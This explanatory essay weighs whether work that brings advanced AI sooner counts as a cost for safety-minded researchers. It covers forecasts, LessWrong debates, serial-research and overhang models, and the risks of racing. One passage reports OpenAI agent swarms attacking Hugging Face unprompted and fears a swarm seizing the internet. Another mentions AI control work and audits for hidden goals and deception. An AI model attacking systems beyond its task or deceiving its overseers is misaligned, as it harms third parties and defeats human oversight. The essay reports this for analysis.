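# Should Shortening AI Timelines Count as a Cost in Safety-Motivated Career and Research Decisions?

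## What does it mean to count shorter AI timelines as a cost?

An AI timeline is the time someone expects to pass before artificial intelligence reaches a stated level, such as matching humans at most intellectual work. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI generally want that time to be long, so that there is time to learn how to make AI systems do what their designers intend (the research field called alignment), pass laws, and keep thieves and hostile states away from the models. But much of the work open to them could also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work. For example, a safety researcher at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its day, helps that company succeed, and a paper that explains how a model works inside may help a rival build a better one.

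Counting shorter timelines as a cost means treating that lost time as a reason against taking a job, starting a project, or publishing. Some people in the field think it shouldn't count at all. Others count it but expect it to be tiny in most cases, and a few give it so much weight that they turn down whole categories of work. They have debated this mostly on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, and often in the comments.

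### Timelines and current forecasts

People who talk about AI timelines have different endpoints in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several, including the first system with some particular ability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That last point is the natural deadline for anyone planning safety work, but forecasters mostly predict when AI will gain particular abilities, because they can define and check those.

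A timeline is a spread of probabilities over dates rather than a single date. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Here, shortening timelines means causing the whole spread to move earlier. Forecasters also say their timelines "shortened" when they learn something that makes them expect AI sooner. Learning this doesn't make AI arrive sooner, and only causing the change raises a moral question.

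Forecasts made in 2026 disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the short end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In late October, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In June, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050, assuming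 it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel set a demanding standard. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean forecast comparison *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it requires AI to outdo the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it.

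The rest is disagreement about evidence. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated in November that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI itself causing most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz read the same estimate and still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, saying that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the well-known charts imply, and that the gap is growing. On the other side, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, had underestimated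 progress the most, while company leaders had overestimated it a little. That record is a reason to be cautious about the late dates, although 18 months is a short test of a forecast for 2050.

How much "it might cost a week" matters depends on which of these dates one expects. If the decisive system would arrive at the end of 2027, about 58 weeks from mid-November 2026, bringing it forward by one week removes nearly 2% of the time left. With the Metaculus date, a week is about half a percent, and with 2050 it is less than a tenth of one percent. A year is almost all of the remaining time on the shortest forecast, a quarter on the middle one and about 4% on the longest. People who disagree over whether a given job "matters for timelines" may therefore agree on how much it would speed up AI but expect different dates.

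Forecasters also revise their timelines by far more than any one person could plausibly change the actual date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A real acceleration of one week would be undetectable among revisions of that size, so nobody can tell from later forecasts how much a particular paper sped up AI development.

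### How a job, paper, product or investment brings AI sooner

People can shorten timelines most directly through their own work. An engineer who finds a more efficient way to train a model lets their employer reach a given level of ability earlier or with less computing power. Work like this, which mainly makes AI systems more capable or more widely used, is called capabilities work.

Money is a second route, sometimes an indirect one. An investor who funds an AI company pays for researchers and chips. A programmer who builds a popular application on someone else's model adds to that company's revenue and shows investors that there is demand, so they invest more and the company trains a larger model. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (307th, 2023), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous user, quotes an earlier advice column in which Mowshowitz ranked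 these activities. He put direct capabilities work and direct funding of it among the worst, and considered work on the core abilities of language models worse than work on applications, but added that the more promising an application was, the more he would worry about it. Publicity also attracts attention and investment, though he thought an ordinary person without a large audience could do little harm that way.

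When a laboratory publishes how it solved a problem, others can skip their own search, including the dead ends. Anthropic faced this concern after letting METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for a report published on 5 November 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but weighed this against the risk of giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also said that the material was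 commercially sensitive, so the case does not show how much the concern about speed would have mattered by itself.

On every route, the effect is the difference from what would have happened otherwise. If another group would have published the same method a month later, the first paper brought that method forward by a month at most. It brought advanced AI forward by less than that if something else, such as the supply of chips, was limiting progress.

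### Costs, harms and side effects

Philosophers call a consideration pro tanto when it counts for or against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose a researcher finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and publishing the method would also bring advanced AI forward by two days. Someone who treats shorter timelines as a pro tanto cost would count the two days against publishing. Whether publishing does net harm also depends on how valuable the detection method is. A person can therefore count lost time as a cost in every case and still publish every time. Likewise, showing that a project did more good than harm does not show that the lost time was harmless.

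Safety work is work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and it includes governance and security as well as alignment research. It is defined by its aim, whereas capabilities work is defined by its effect, so one project can be both. When safety work also raises general AI ability, people in the field call that side effect a capabilities externality. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the usual example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up AI risk early, supports interpretability research but has encouraged researchers to keep it closed to the extent that their understanding could significantly advance the frontier. 307th doubts that safety and capabilities work can be cleanly separated, because working out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build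 a general intelligence, so promising alignment research will tend to have uses for capabilities.

### The 2023 exchange on LessWrong

307th's post argues against one way of slowing AI, and first sorts the ways by whom they affect. Government enforcement, through regulation or bans, affects everyone, or at least a large group not selected for its views on AI risk. Voluntary coordination would be an agreement among, say, OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic to pause capabilities work, and it can bind only organisations that already worry about the danger. Individual withdrawal means that a person turns down a job or project, or decides not to publish, for fear of speeding up AI.

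307th criticizes individual withdrawal from AI work, which takes three forms. People decline to work on capabilities. They hold back alignment research, as MIRI did in 2018 when it decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. And they avoid AI in general, including applications and investments. 307th argues that withdrawal can never stop AI development while most of the field sees no serious risk, because only the worried people leave and everyone else carries on. Withdrawal only causes some delay, which 307th calls a minor slowdown, leaving readers to guess its length. 307th does not claim that slowing AI is always bad, but argues that withdrawal sets back alignment research and leaves fewer worried people inside the companies that matter.

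Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He restated the post's points more mildly, treating them all as considerations that could be outweighed, and added others that he thought it lacked: if fewer worried people join the leading companies, a smaller share of the staff there will care about the risk, but those companies will presumably also make somewhat less progress. He favored deciding case by case. In his view, a person who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what the work consists of, whether the promised advocacy is happening, and who is influencing whom, while an investor should ask what would happen without the investment. Byrnes said that he decides this way about his own ideas, publishing some and withholding others, and that he never knows whether he has chosen correctly.

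In reply, 307th objected that Byrnes was treating safety and timelines as equal concerns. 307th wrote that most people would do more good if they dropped the thought "I'm worried this will advance timelines" altogether and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Part of 307th's reasoning was that fear distorts how people judge uncertain effects.

Byrnes found this confused. He said that he cares about safety, and that time is one of the things that contribute to it, by allowing more technical research and perhaps better institutions. Someone could argue that shorter timelines, other things equal, do not make a good outcome less likely, and so are not a cost. Byrnes strongly disagrees with that view, but he recognises it as a position someone could hold. If shorter timelines are a cost, however, he argued that nobody should ignore them, because some actions shorten timelines negligibly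 for a much larger benefit while others shorten them massively for almost none, and a person who has decided in advance not to think about timelines cannot tell which kind of action they are considering.

307th chose neither option, answering that it is reasonable to stay agnostic about whether slowing AI is good because the trade-offs people are making look bad on almost any view. In another comment, 307th tried to show that this holds even under unfavourable premises, including that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had brought superintelligence one to five years closer. 307th argued that even then, the three companies' leaders had improved the odds of survival by speaking publicly about the danger. In the same comment, 307th said that some assumptions would reverse this conclusion, for example if a total halt to AI development were unachievable and the other premises still held.

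### Sign, size and procedure

The two were partly answering different questions. A small piece of notation makes the difference visible. Let *B* be the safety benefit of an action, Δ*t* the time by which it brings advanced AI forward, and *h* the harm done by each unit of time lost. If the effects simply add up, the value of the action is

*V* = *B* − *h*Δ*t*.

The claim about sign concerns whether *h* is positive, meaning that less time is bad, other things equal. Byrnes holds that it is. Someone who thinks that faster progress now makes the later, more dangerous period easier to manage, or that delay itself does serious harm, may hold that *h* is zero or negative. The sign of *h* doesn't depend on facts about any particular person's career.

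The question of size is how large *h*Δ*t* is compared with *B*, and commenters under 307th's post contradicted each other on this. One wrote that the net effect of all AI safety researchers on timelines "effectively rounds to zero", with some interpretability work as the most likely exception. Another thought it clear that some people in the alignment community had already shortened timelines significantly. Both can accept that less time is bad. 307th's agnostic reply, that withdrawal is a poor trade on nearly any view of slowing AI, also concerns size. It implies that *h*Δ*t* is small compared with *B* in nearly all the disputed cases, whatever the exact value of *h*.

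The remaining question is whether to estimate *h*Δ*t* before each decision. Byrnes would estimate it every time, while 307th would have most people leave it out. Soares has asked people who push the frontier of AI capabilities directly and for its own sake to stop. This is close to a blanket rule, though he exempts capability gains that are a regretted side effect of alignment research. MIRI's 2018 policy is a default that an explicit decision can override.

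Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person may leave timelines out of every decision because *h* is zero, because Δ*t* is always negligible, or because trying to estimate it distorts judgement more than it informs it. Evidence against one of these reasons would not refute the other two. Someone can also agree with Byrnes that less time is bad and that a single job sometimes shortens timelines considerably, but still reject his procedure because they think people with an attractive job offer are poor judges of what accepting it would do.

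## Why might less time mean more danger?

The harm done by each unit of lost time, *h*, is positive only if people would have used that time to lower the risk of catastrophe and can't make up for the loss by working faster or hiring more staff. A catastrophe doesn't become more likely just because it would come sooner. Some people still think it obvious that *h* is positive. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by writers at the AI company Conjecture, calls it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI if unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. There are arguments that both conditions hold for technical research, for the work researchers do with each generation of AI systems, and for laws and institutions.

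### Research that more people can't speed up

Soares argued in 2022 that extra researchers can make up for lost years in only part of alignment research. Observing how current models behave is parallel work, because many people can do it at the same time. Other work is serial. Its steps must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it. He expects this of theoretical work on minds and optimization, where researchers may have to find the right concepts before they can state the problem properly.

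His toy model assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 fall into four chunks, each of which takes 25 years however many people are available. The four chunks can run in parallel, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. Forty people could finish it in that time, with four on the serial chunks and 36 supplying the other 900 person-years. Adding more researchers wouldn't make it any faster.

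Suppose that AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, so each of the four serial chunks ends up a year short. Alignment then fails even if the same project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares used the model against researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most of them are making progress on the parallel work while losing serial time, which is the bottleneck.

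With fixed numbers, the model has a cliff. Losing two years is fatal if AGI is between 25 and 27 years away. If it is 40 years away the loss costs nothing, and if it is ten years away alignment fails either way. In reality nobody knows how long the serial work will take or when AGI will arrive. Let *T* be the time until AGI and *S* the length of the longest serial chain. Research finishes in time when *T* is at least *S*, so bringing AGI forward by Δ*t* makes the difference only when the margin is smaller than Δ*t*. The added risk is

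*P*(0 ≤ *T* − *S* < Δ*t*).

Suppose someone thinks the margin could be anything from ten years too short to ten years to spare, with every value equally likely. Each lost year then adds 5 percentage points of risk, and each lost week adds about 0.1. Because this person doesn't know whether there is enough time, even a small loss adds some risk.

The formula also implies that the argument should be most persuasive to people who think the remaining serial work will take about as long as the remaining time. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and believes that alignment needs another 25 serial years should expect failure whether or not another month is lost. Soares wrote that "decades" of alignment progress would require longer timelines than his median forecast, but that he expects there to have been more time in the futures where things go well.

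### Is alignment research really serial?

Soares's evidence comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for some years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to see past it, replaces those concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, the field won't complete them in five years, however much money and talent it attracts. He has also observed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a talented newcomer tends to start a new line of work instead of helping to finish an existing one sooner.

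All of his historical examples come from theoretical work. A commenter under his post pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, because researchers don't know what a solution would involve even in principle. A different commenter asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, a project that only adds to the parallel part of capabilities research may not bring AGI much closer, in which case it would take little time away from serial alignment research.

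Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, sees the field's progress differently. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their output. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because such systems can exhibit problems like deception. He also thinks it is hard to work productively on the more difficult alignment problems before someone has implemented the basic solutions. In his account, the work also happens in sequence, but the lack of a working method or a capable enough model holds up each step. If he is right, extra years with weak models would do little to speed up the work.

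In the same post, Christiano complained that "the safety community is taking weak arguments too seriously". He was writing about predictions of how RLHF would eventually fail, but the complaint also applies to the serial claim. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration, and no one can infer from the history of algebraic geometry how long the chain is in alignment.

Researchers could get better evidence by taking the alignment results they now rely on, tracing which earlier results each one needed, and comparing the time between steps before and after the field grew. If Soares is right, growth should have multiplied the number of experiments while the conceptual steps stayed about as slow as before. Christiano's view would gain support if work with stronger models kept settling conceptual questions that theorists had been stuck on.

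AI systems that do research themselves would be a harder test, since they might get through in months a chain of reasoning that takes people decades. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto cites a claimed AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as an example of how fast AI is advancing. If the solution holds up, AI has made progress where generations of mathematicians had not. But the Navier–Stokes problem was already precisely stated, and Soares's worry is about finding the right way to state the alignment problem. People would also have to check any new concepts an AI system proposed. *Can we safely automate alignment research* partly answers this concern by suggesting that automated researchers could begin with empirical work, including tests of the methods people would use to evaluate the rest.

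### Less time with each generation of systems

Alignment may not need a complete theory. One commenter suggested that practical methods could be enough if they work on human-level AI, because that AI could then help people develop methods for its successor. On this view, how long researchers have with each generation before the next arrives matters more than the date of AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research. They are responding to people who think a country, usually the United States, should speed up its AI development to reach AGI before its rivals. Supporters of racing can say that slowing down does little for safety, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the research, so slower AI also means slower alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers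 also need time with those systems. If racing doubles the speed of development at every point, a new system replaces each one twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to work with it and have made less safety progress by the time AI reaches any given level.

The argument is easier to examine as a formula. Let *v*(*c*) be the speed at which AI passes through ability level *c*, and *r*(*c*) the rate at which researchers make safety progress with systems of that level. The progress they have made by level *C* is

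*A*(*C*) = ∫ *r*(*c*) / *v*(*c*) d*c*, taken from 0 to *C*.

The formula allows for the possibility that better AI assistants may raise *r* at the higher levels. Doubling *v* still halves *A* if racing leaves *r* unchanged. The extra investment a race attracts might raise *r*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to lower it, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to put their people and AI systems to work on capabilities.

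Another argument draws on a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, each developer has a safety range, which is the level of AI capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the level it has developed or deployed. The developer is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, capabilities research raises the frontier, and risk evaluation, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, tracks and forecasts both. When the frontier is about to overtake the range, the developer has to hold back. Carlsmith calls the ability to do so "capability restraint".

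Suppose the safety range is at level 50 and rises by two levels a month, while the frontier is at 45 and rises by three. The frontier will catch up in five months. A developer that can slow its frontier to two levels a month stays safe. If competition makes that impossible, its evaluators can still warn it when the danger will begin, but it can't respond by slowing down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that much of safety research depends on restraint. Companies test models for dangerous abilities and audit them for hidden goals so that they can stop if they find something. Some researchers work on AI control, which tries to make a model safe to use even if it may be working against its users. Most of them admit that their methods cover only a limited range of model abilities. All of this work is much less useful if nobody can stop, and racing makes stopping harder.

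The argument about time with each generation applies to a single employee on a small scale, because an engineer who brings the next model forward by a day leaves everyone studying the current one with a day less. The argument about whether the company can stop when a test goes badly applies less, because that depends mostly on its competitors, its managers and the law, and one engineer's productivity has little effect on any of these.

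### Time for laws and institutions

Technical alignment would not address several of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power. A country that was losing the race might start a war to prevent its rival from winning, and competition might lead people to hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they lost control of their own institutions. The remedies include treaties, security measures and laws, which better machine learning doesn't produce by itself. Democratic legislation takes time, especially with proper public discussion. A race also encourages companies and governments to keep secrets, which leaves the public with less information to discuss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help a little here, citing evidence that language models can improve political deliberation.

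In a military crisis, even minutes matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will leave commanders less time to decide, making errors more likely and hotlines between governments less useful. An AI race would make this worse by raising tension and leaving less time to negotiate agreements that reduce nuclear danger.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also complained about slow institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The Indian Express later quoted him, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, as writing that "passing laws can take time" and that AI companies should therefore agree on standards in the meantime.

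However, the slowness of institutions makes extra time valuable only if they would use it. Losing a year could prevent a legislature from finishing a law it is halfway through drafting, but would make little difference if the legislature is ignoring AI. The strength of this argument therefore depends on what governments would have done with the extra time, which is harder to predict than what a research group would have done.

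### What is a month or a year worth?

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay's stated goal is "pacing the frontier", which it links to a July 2026 open letter of the same name. By pacing he means that companies keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this.

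Amodei's estimate assumes that developers will spend the extra time on alignment and that they can learn from today's models how to make later ones safe. He didn't believe the second of these in 2023, when there were already calls for a pause. He wrote that studying alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He also assumes that companies can remove most of the danger by working carefully. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful work can't do that, a year of it will achieve less than Amodei expects.

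"Greatly" could mean anything from a modest fraction of the risk to most of it. A commenter under Soares's 2022 post did offer a number, though only as a feeling. The commenter was thinking of the period between the moment when people understand roughly what will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of this period is worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If that is right, the value of extra time depends on how long the period would have been anyway:

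| Length without the delay | One extra month | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.06–0.12% | 0.5–1% | 0.8–1.6% |
| 4 years | 0.015–0.03% | 0.16–0.32% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.006–0.012% | 0.07–0.14% | 0.13–0.26% |

A month is worth about ten times as much if the whole period would have lasted one year as it is if the period would have lasted ten. Even so, the figures for two years look small compared with Amodei's "greatly". This may be partly because Amodei means time that companies deliberately spend on alignment, whereas the commenter was valuing a longer period in general. Another commenter rejected the estimate, expecting people to build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, which would make the period's length negative.

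Christiano considered a much smaller change. He wrote that starting the public awakening that followed ChatGPT a week earlier was "not a major cost", and possibly a benefit, because so little work to reduce AI risk was done in a typical week of 2018. By the same reasoning, losing a week in 2026 would do more harm, since far more people now work on the problem and they have better models to study.

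Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous period will last six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waiting periods total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay that Amodei had said would help. The real delay would be even smaller, because Anthropic's staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

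### From a coordinated delay to one person's choice

Even if everyone agreed on the value of an extra year, a person choosing a job couldn't divide that value by 365 to find how much losing a day matters. Amodei describes a year in which all the leading developers slow down together, and he argues that they could then do the safety work without giving up their commercial position or America's lead. When a single engineer turns down a job, the rest of the industry carries on, as 307th pointed out.

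Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table shows the same difficulty between countries. If neither of two rivals races, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, supporters of racing might give each side 2 points, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 to reflect the dangers. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and this change doesn't affect the order, so each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Showing that a race is dangerous therefore isn't enough to show that slowing down alone is better. They respond that a country can influence whether its rival races, through agreements and perhaps through deterrence. One person who declines a job has hardly any such influence.

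Coordination may not happen either. According to Alberto, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump refused to slow down and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Someone who gives an agreement a 10% chance should count only a tenth of its value when deciding whether to campaign for one. To decide whether to publish a paper, they need to ask how many days the paper would take off the timeline, since publishing it won't determine what the US and Chinese governments do.

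People can also plan around an agreed delay. A company that knows it has an extra year can start and staff a year-long safety project, and regulators can schedule inspections. If AGI comes three days later because somebody withheld a paper, safety researchers still get three more days of work, but they can't plan around them because nobody knows about the delay.

The direction of the effect still carries over, at least if we set aside any harm that delay itself does. Amodei's year would be valuable because people would spend it making AI safer, and some people already do that on an ordinary working day. Anyone who supports a coordinated slowdown for his reasons should therefore agree that if their own work shortens timelines by a day, that is a loss, even if the day is worth much less than a day of the slowdown.

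## Could faster progress now leave more useful time later?

A researcher who brings today's AI forward by a day may bring dangerous AI forward by less than a day. If progress is then slower than it would otherwise have been, safety researchers get back some of the lost time later, when they may be able to do more with it. People who make this argument usually explain it using the idea of an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in AI ability.

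### How an overhang builds up

AI ability depends on chips, data, money and research methods, and slowing one usually leaves the others growing. If a government bans the training of more capable models for five years, chipmakers keep improving their chips, so when the ban ends a company can afford to train a much larger model than before. Ability then jumps towards the level it would have reached without the ban. After five years with old models, safety researchers get several new generations in quick succession.

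Unused potential can also build up in existing models, when they are capable of more than anyone has yet got them to do. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano making this point about RLHF. He wrote that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

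If he is right, speeding up progress now uses up potential that would otherwise have contributed to a later jump. People find out sooner what AI can do and adjust their spending gradually, and the last stretch before dangerous systems takes longer. During that stretch, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do as much harm.

### Christiano's calculation

In a 2023 comment under the same post, Christiano said it was very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on investors gradually spending more, chips improving, people training for the field and companies building products. Impressive AI speeds all of these up, but each takes time, so none of them moves forward by a full year. On this estimate, losing a year now adds half a year later. If a later year is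 worth twice as much as a present one, the gain cancels the loss.

For example, suppose AI would become good enough to be worth studying in four years, and dangerous four years after that. The acceleration brings the first date a year closer and the second half a year closer, leaving three early years and four and a half late ones. If each late year counts double, the total is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 without the acceleration and 3 + 2 × 4.5 = 12 with it.

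More generally, let *g* be the amount of late time regained for each present year lost, and *w* the value of a late year compared with a present one. The net effect of losing one present year is

*gw* − 1,

measured in present years. Acceleration breaks even when *gw* = 1, and the timeline as a whole shortens by 1 − *g* years. The table gives the net effect for several values of each.

| Late years regained (*g*) | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 10 |
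|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 |

The answer depends heavily on *w*, which nobody has measured. Christiano wrote that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he acknowledged that the average gap could be smaller. If later work is ten times as valuable, regaining a tenth of the lost time would be enough to break even.

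Even so, he thought acceleration had turned from good to bad, in expectation, around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he guessed, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and been paying for larger training runs, and the world would have had longer to respond. By 2023 he considered faster progress probably bad on balance. He claimed only that overhang "claws back a lot of the apparent costs". In the notation above, he thought *gw* was probably below 1 but well above zero.

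He was unsure even of that. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had been good, because safety work that year had mattered so little compared with work on later systems. But on the view he held at the time, overhang makes lost time less harmful without making it a benefit, so a project that speeds up AI still needs some other merit to be worth doing.

All of this depends on *g* being above zero. If none of the lost time is recovered later, accelerating AI by three years means every safety researcher loses three years of work.

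### When closing an overhang costs time

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that people can't close an overhang without making AI more capable. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the piece, hardly anyone outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, knew the trick for a few years, and this slowed progress drastically. It says that once the trick became public, companies trained their models to use it and the models improved significantly.

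A commenter disputed this history, arguing that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people working on mathematical problems would have tried it anyway, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. Neither side offered a measurement. Revealing the technique sooner would have shortened timelines by a lot if Conjecture's writers are right, but by very little if the commenter is.

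Another commenter under the post gave two conditions for closing an overhang early to be clearly good. The overhang must be almost certain to close eventually anyway, and closing it early must not lead to further gains in ability. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract investment, or if having better models for longer helps people discover more improvements.

The commenter illustrated this with an imaginary button. Suppose AGI is exactly *X* years away, and pressing the button makes half of the remaining capabilities research happen immediately. Capabilities research then pauses for *X*/2 years before continuing as it would have done. AGI arrives on the same date, but safety researchers have had the halfway models from the start. All the lost early time is regained, so *g* is 1. At the opposite extreme, closing the overhang is the only step left before AGI, so closing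 it brings AGI immediately and *g* is zero.

The calculation doesn't strictly require near-certainty that the overhang would have closed anyway. Let *p* be the chance that it would have, and suppose that no time comes back if it wouldn't have. Closing it early is then worthwhile when *pgw* is greater than 1. With Christiano's illustrative numbers, closing it early breaks even only if *p* is 1, and any lower *p* makes it a loss. If late years are worth four times as much as present ones (*w* = 4) and half the time comes back (*g* = 0.5), a *p* above one half is enough.

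The commenter first said that the prudent choice under uncertainty is to leave the overhang alone, but later retreated to the view that closing an overhang usually gains much less than it loses. Another participant, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, agreed that losing research time is bad but wanted an argument that the loss outweighs the gain, not just a demand that the other side meet a higher standard of proof.

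Conjecture's writers also doubted the story about building GPT-3 in 2010. They agreed that progress had turned harmful around the time of GPT-3's actual release, though they dated the change to GPT-2. They saw today's large, general-purpose language models as only one of several paths the field could have taken, and one of the less safe. They thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 led the field to choose this path by showing how well scaling worked. If so, an earlier GPT-3 would have allowed extra years of study but might also have committed the field to that path ten years sooner.

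### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

If overhangs are common, there should be technologies whose progress stopped for some outside reason and then quickly caught up to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no good example among several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies.

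The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend. Optical cables look more similar on a graph because progress paused and then fully recovered, but no outside event caused that pause. The next generation of cable needed three technical changes to work at the same time, which took engineers longer to achieve.

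The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry at home and producers abroad kept improving their methods. If an overhang had built up, the price of alcohol should have dropped suddenly when the ban ended. There are no comparable price records, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant added that the US Navy between the world wars may have followed a similar pattern, although the navies of the other great powers did not.

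AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and when the ban ended after a conference the following year, strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also convinces investors that a technology has no future, and talented people move to other fields. AI companies buy so many advanced chips that banning AI would probably slow chip development too, leaving less spare computing power to use afterwards. One reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may still be an exception, because most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

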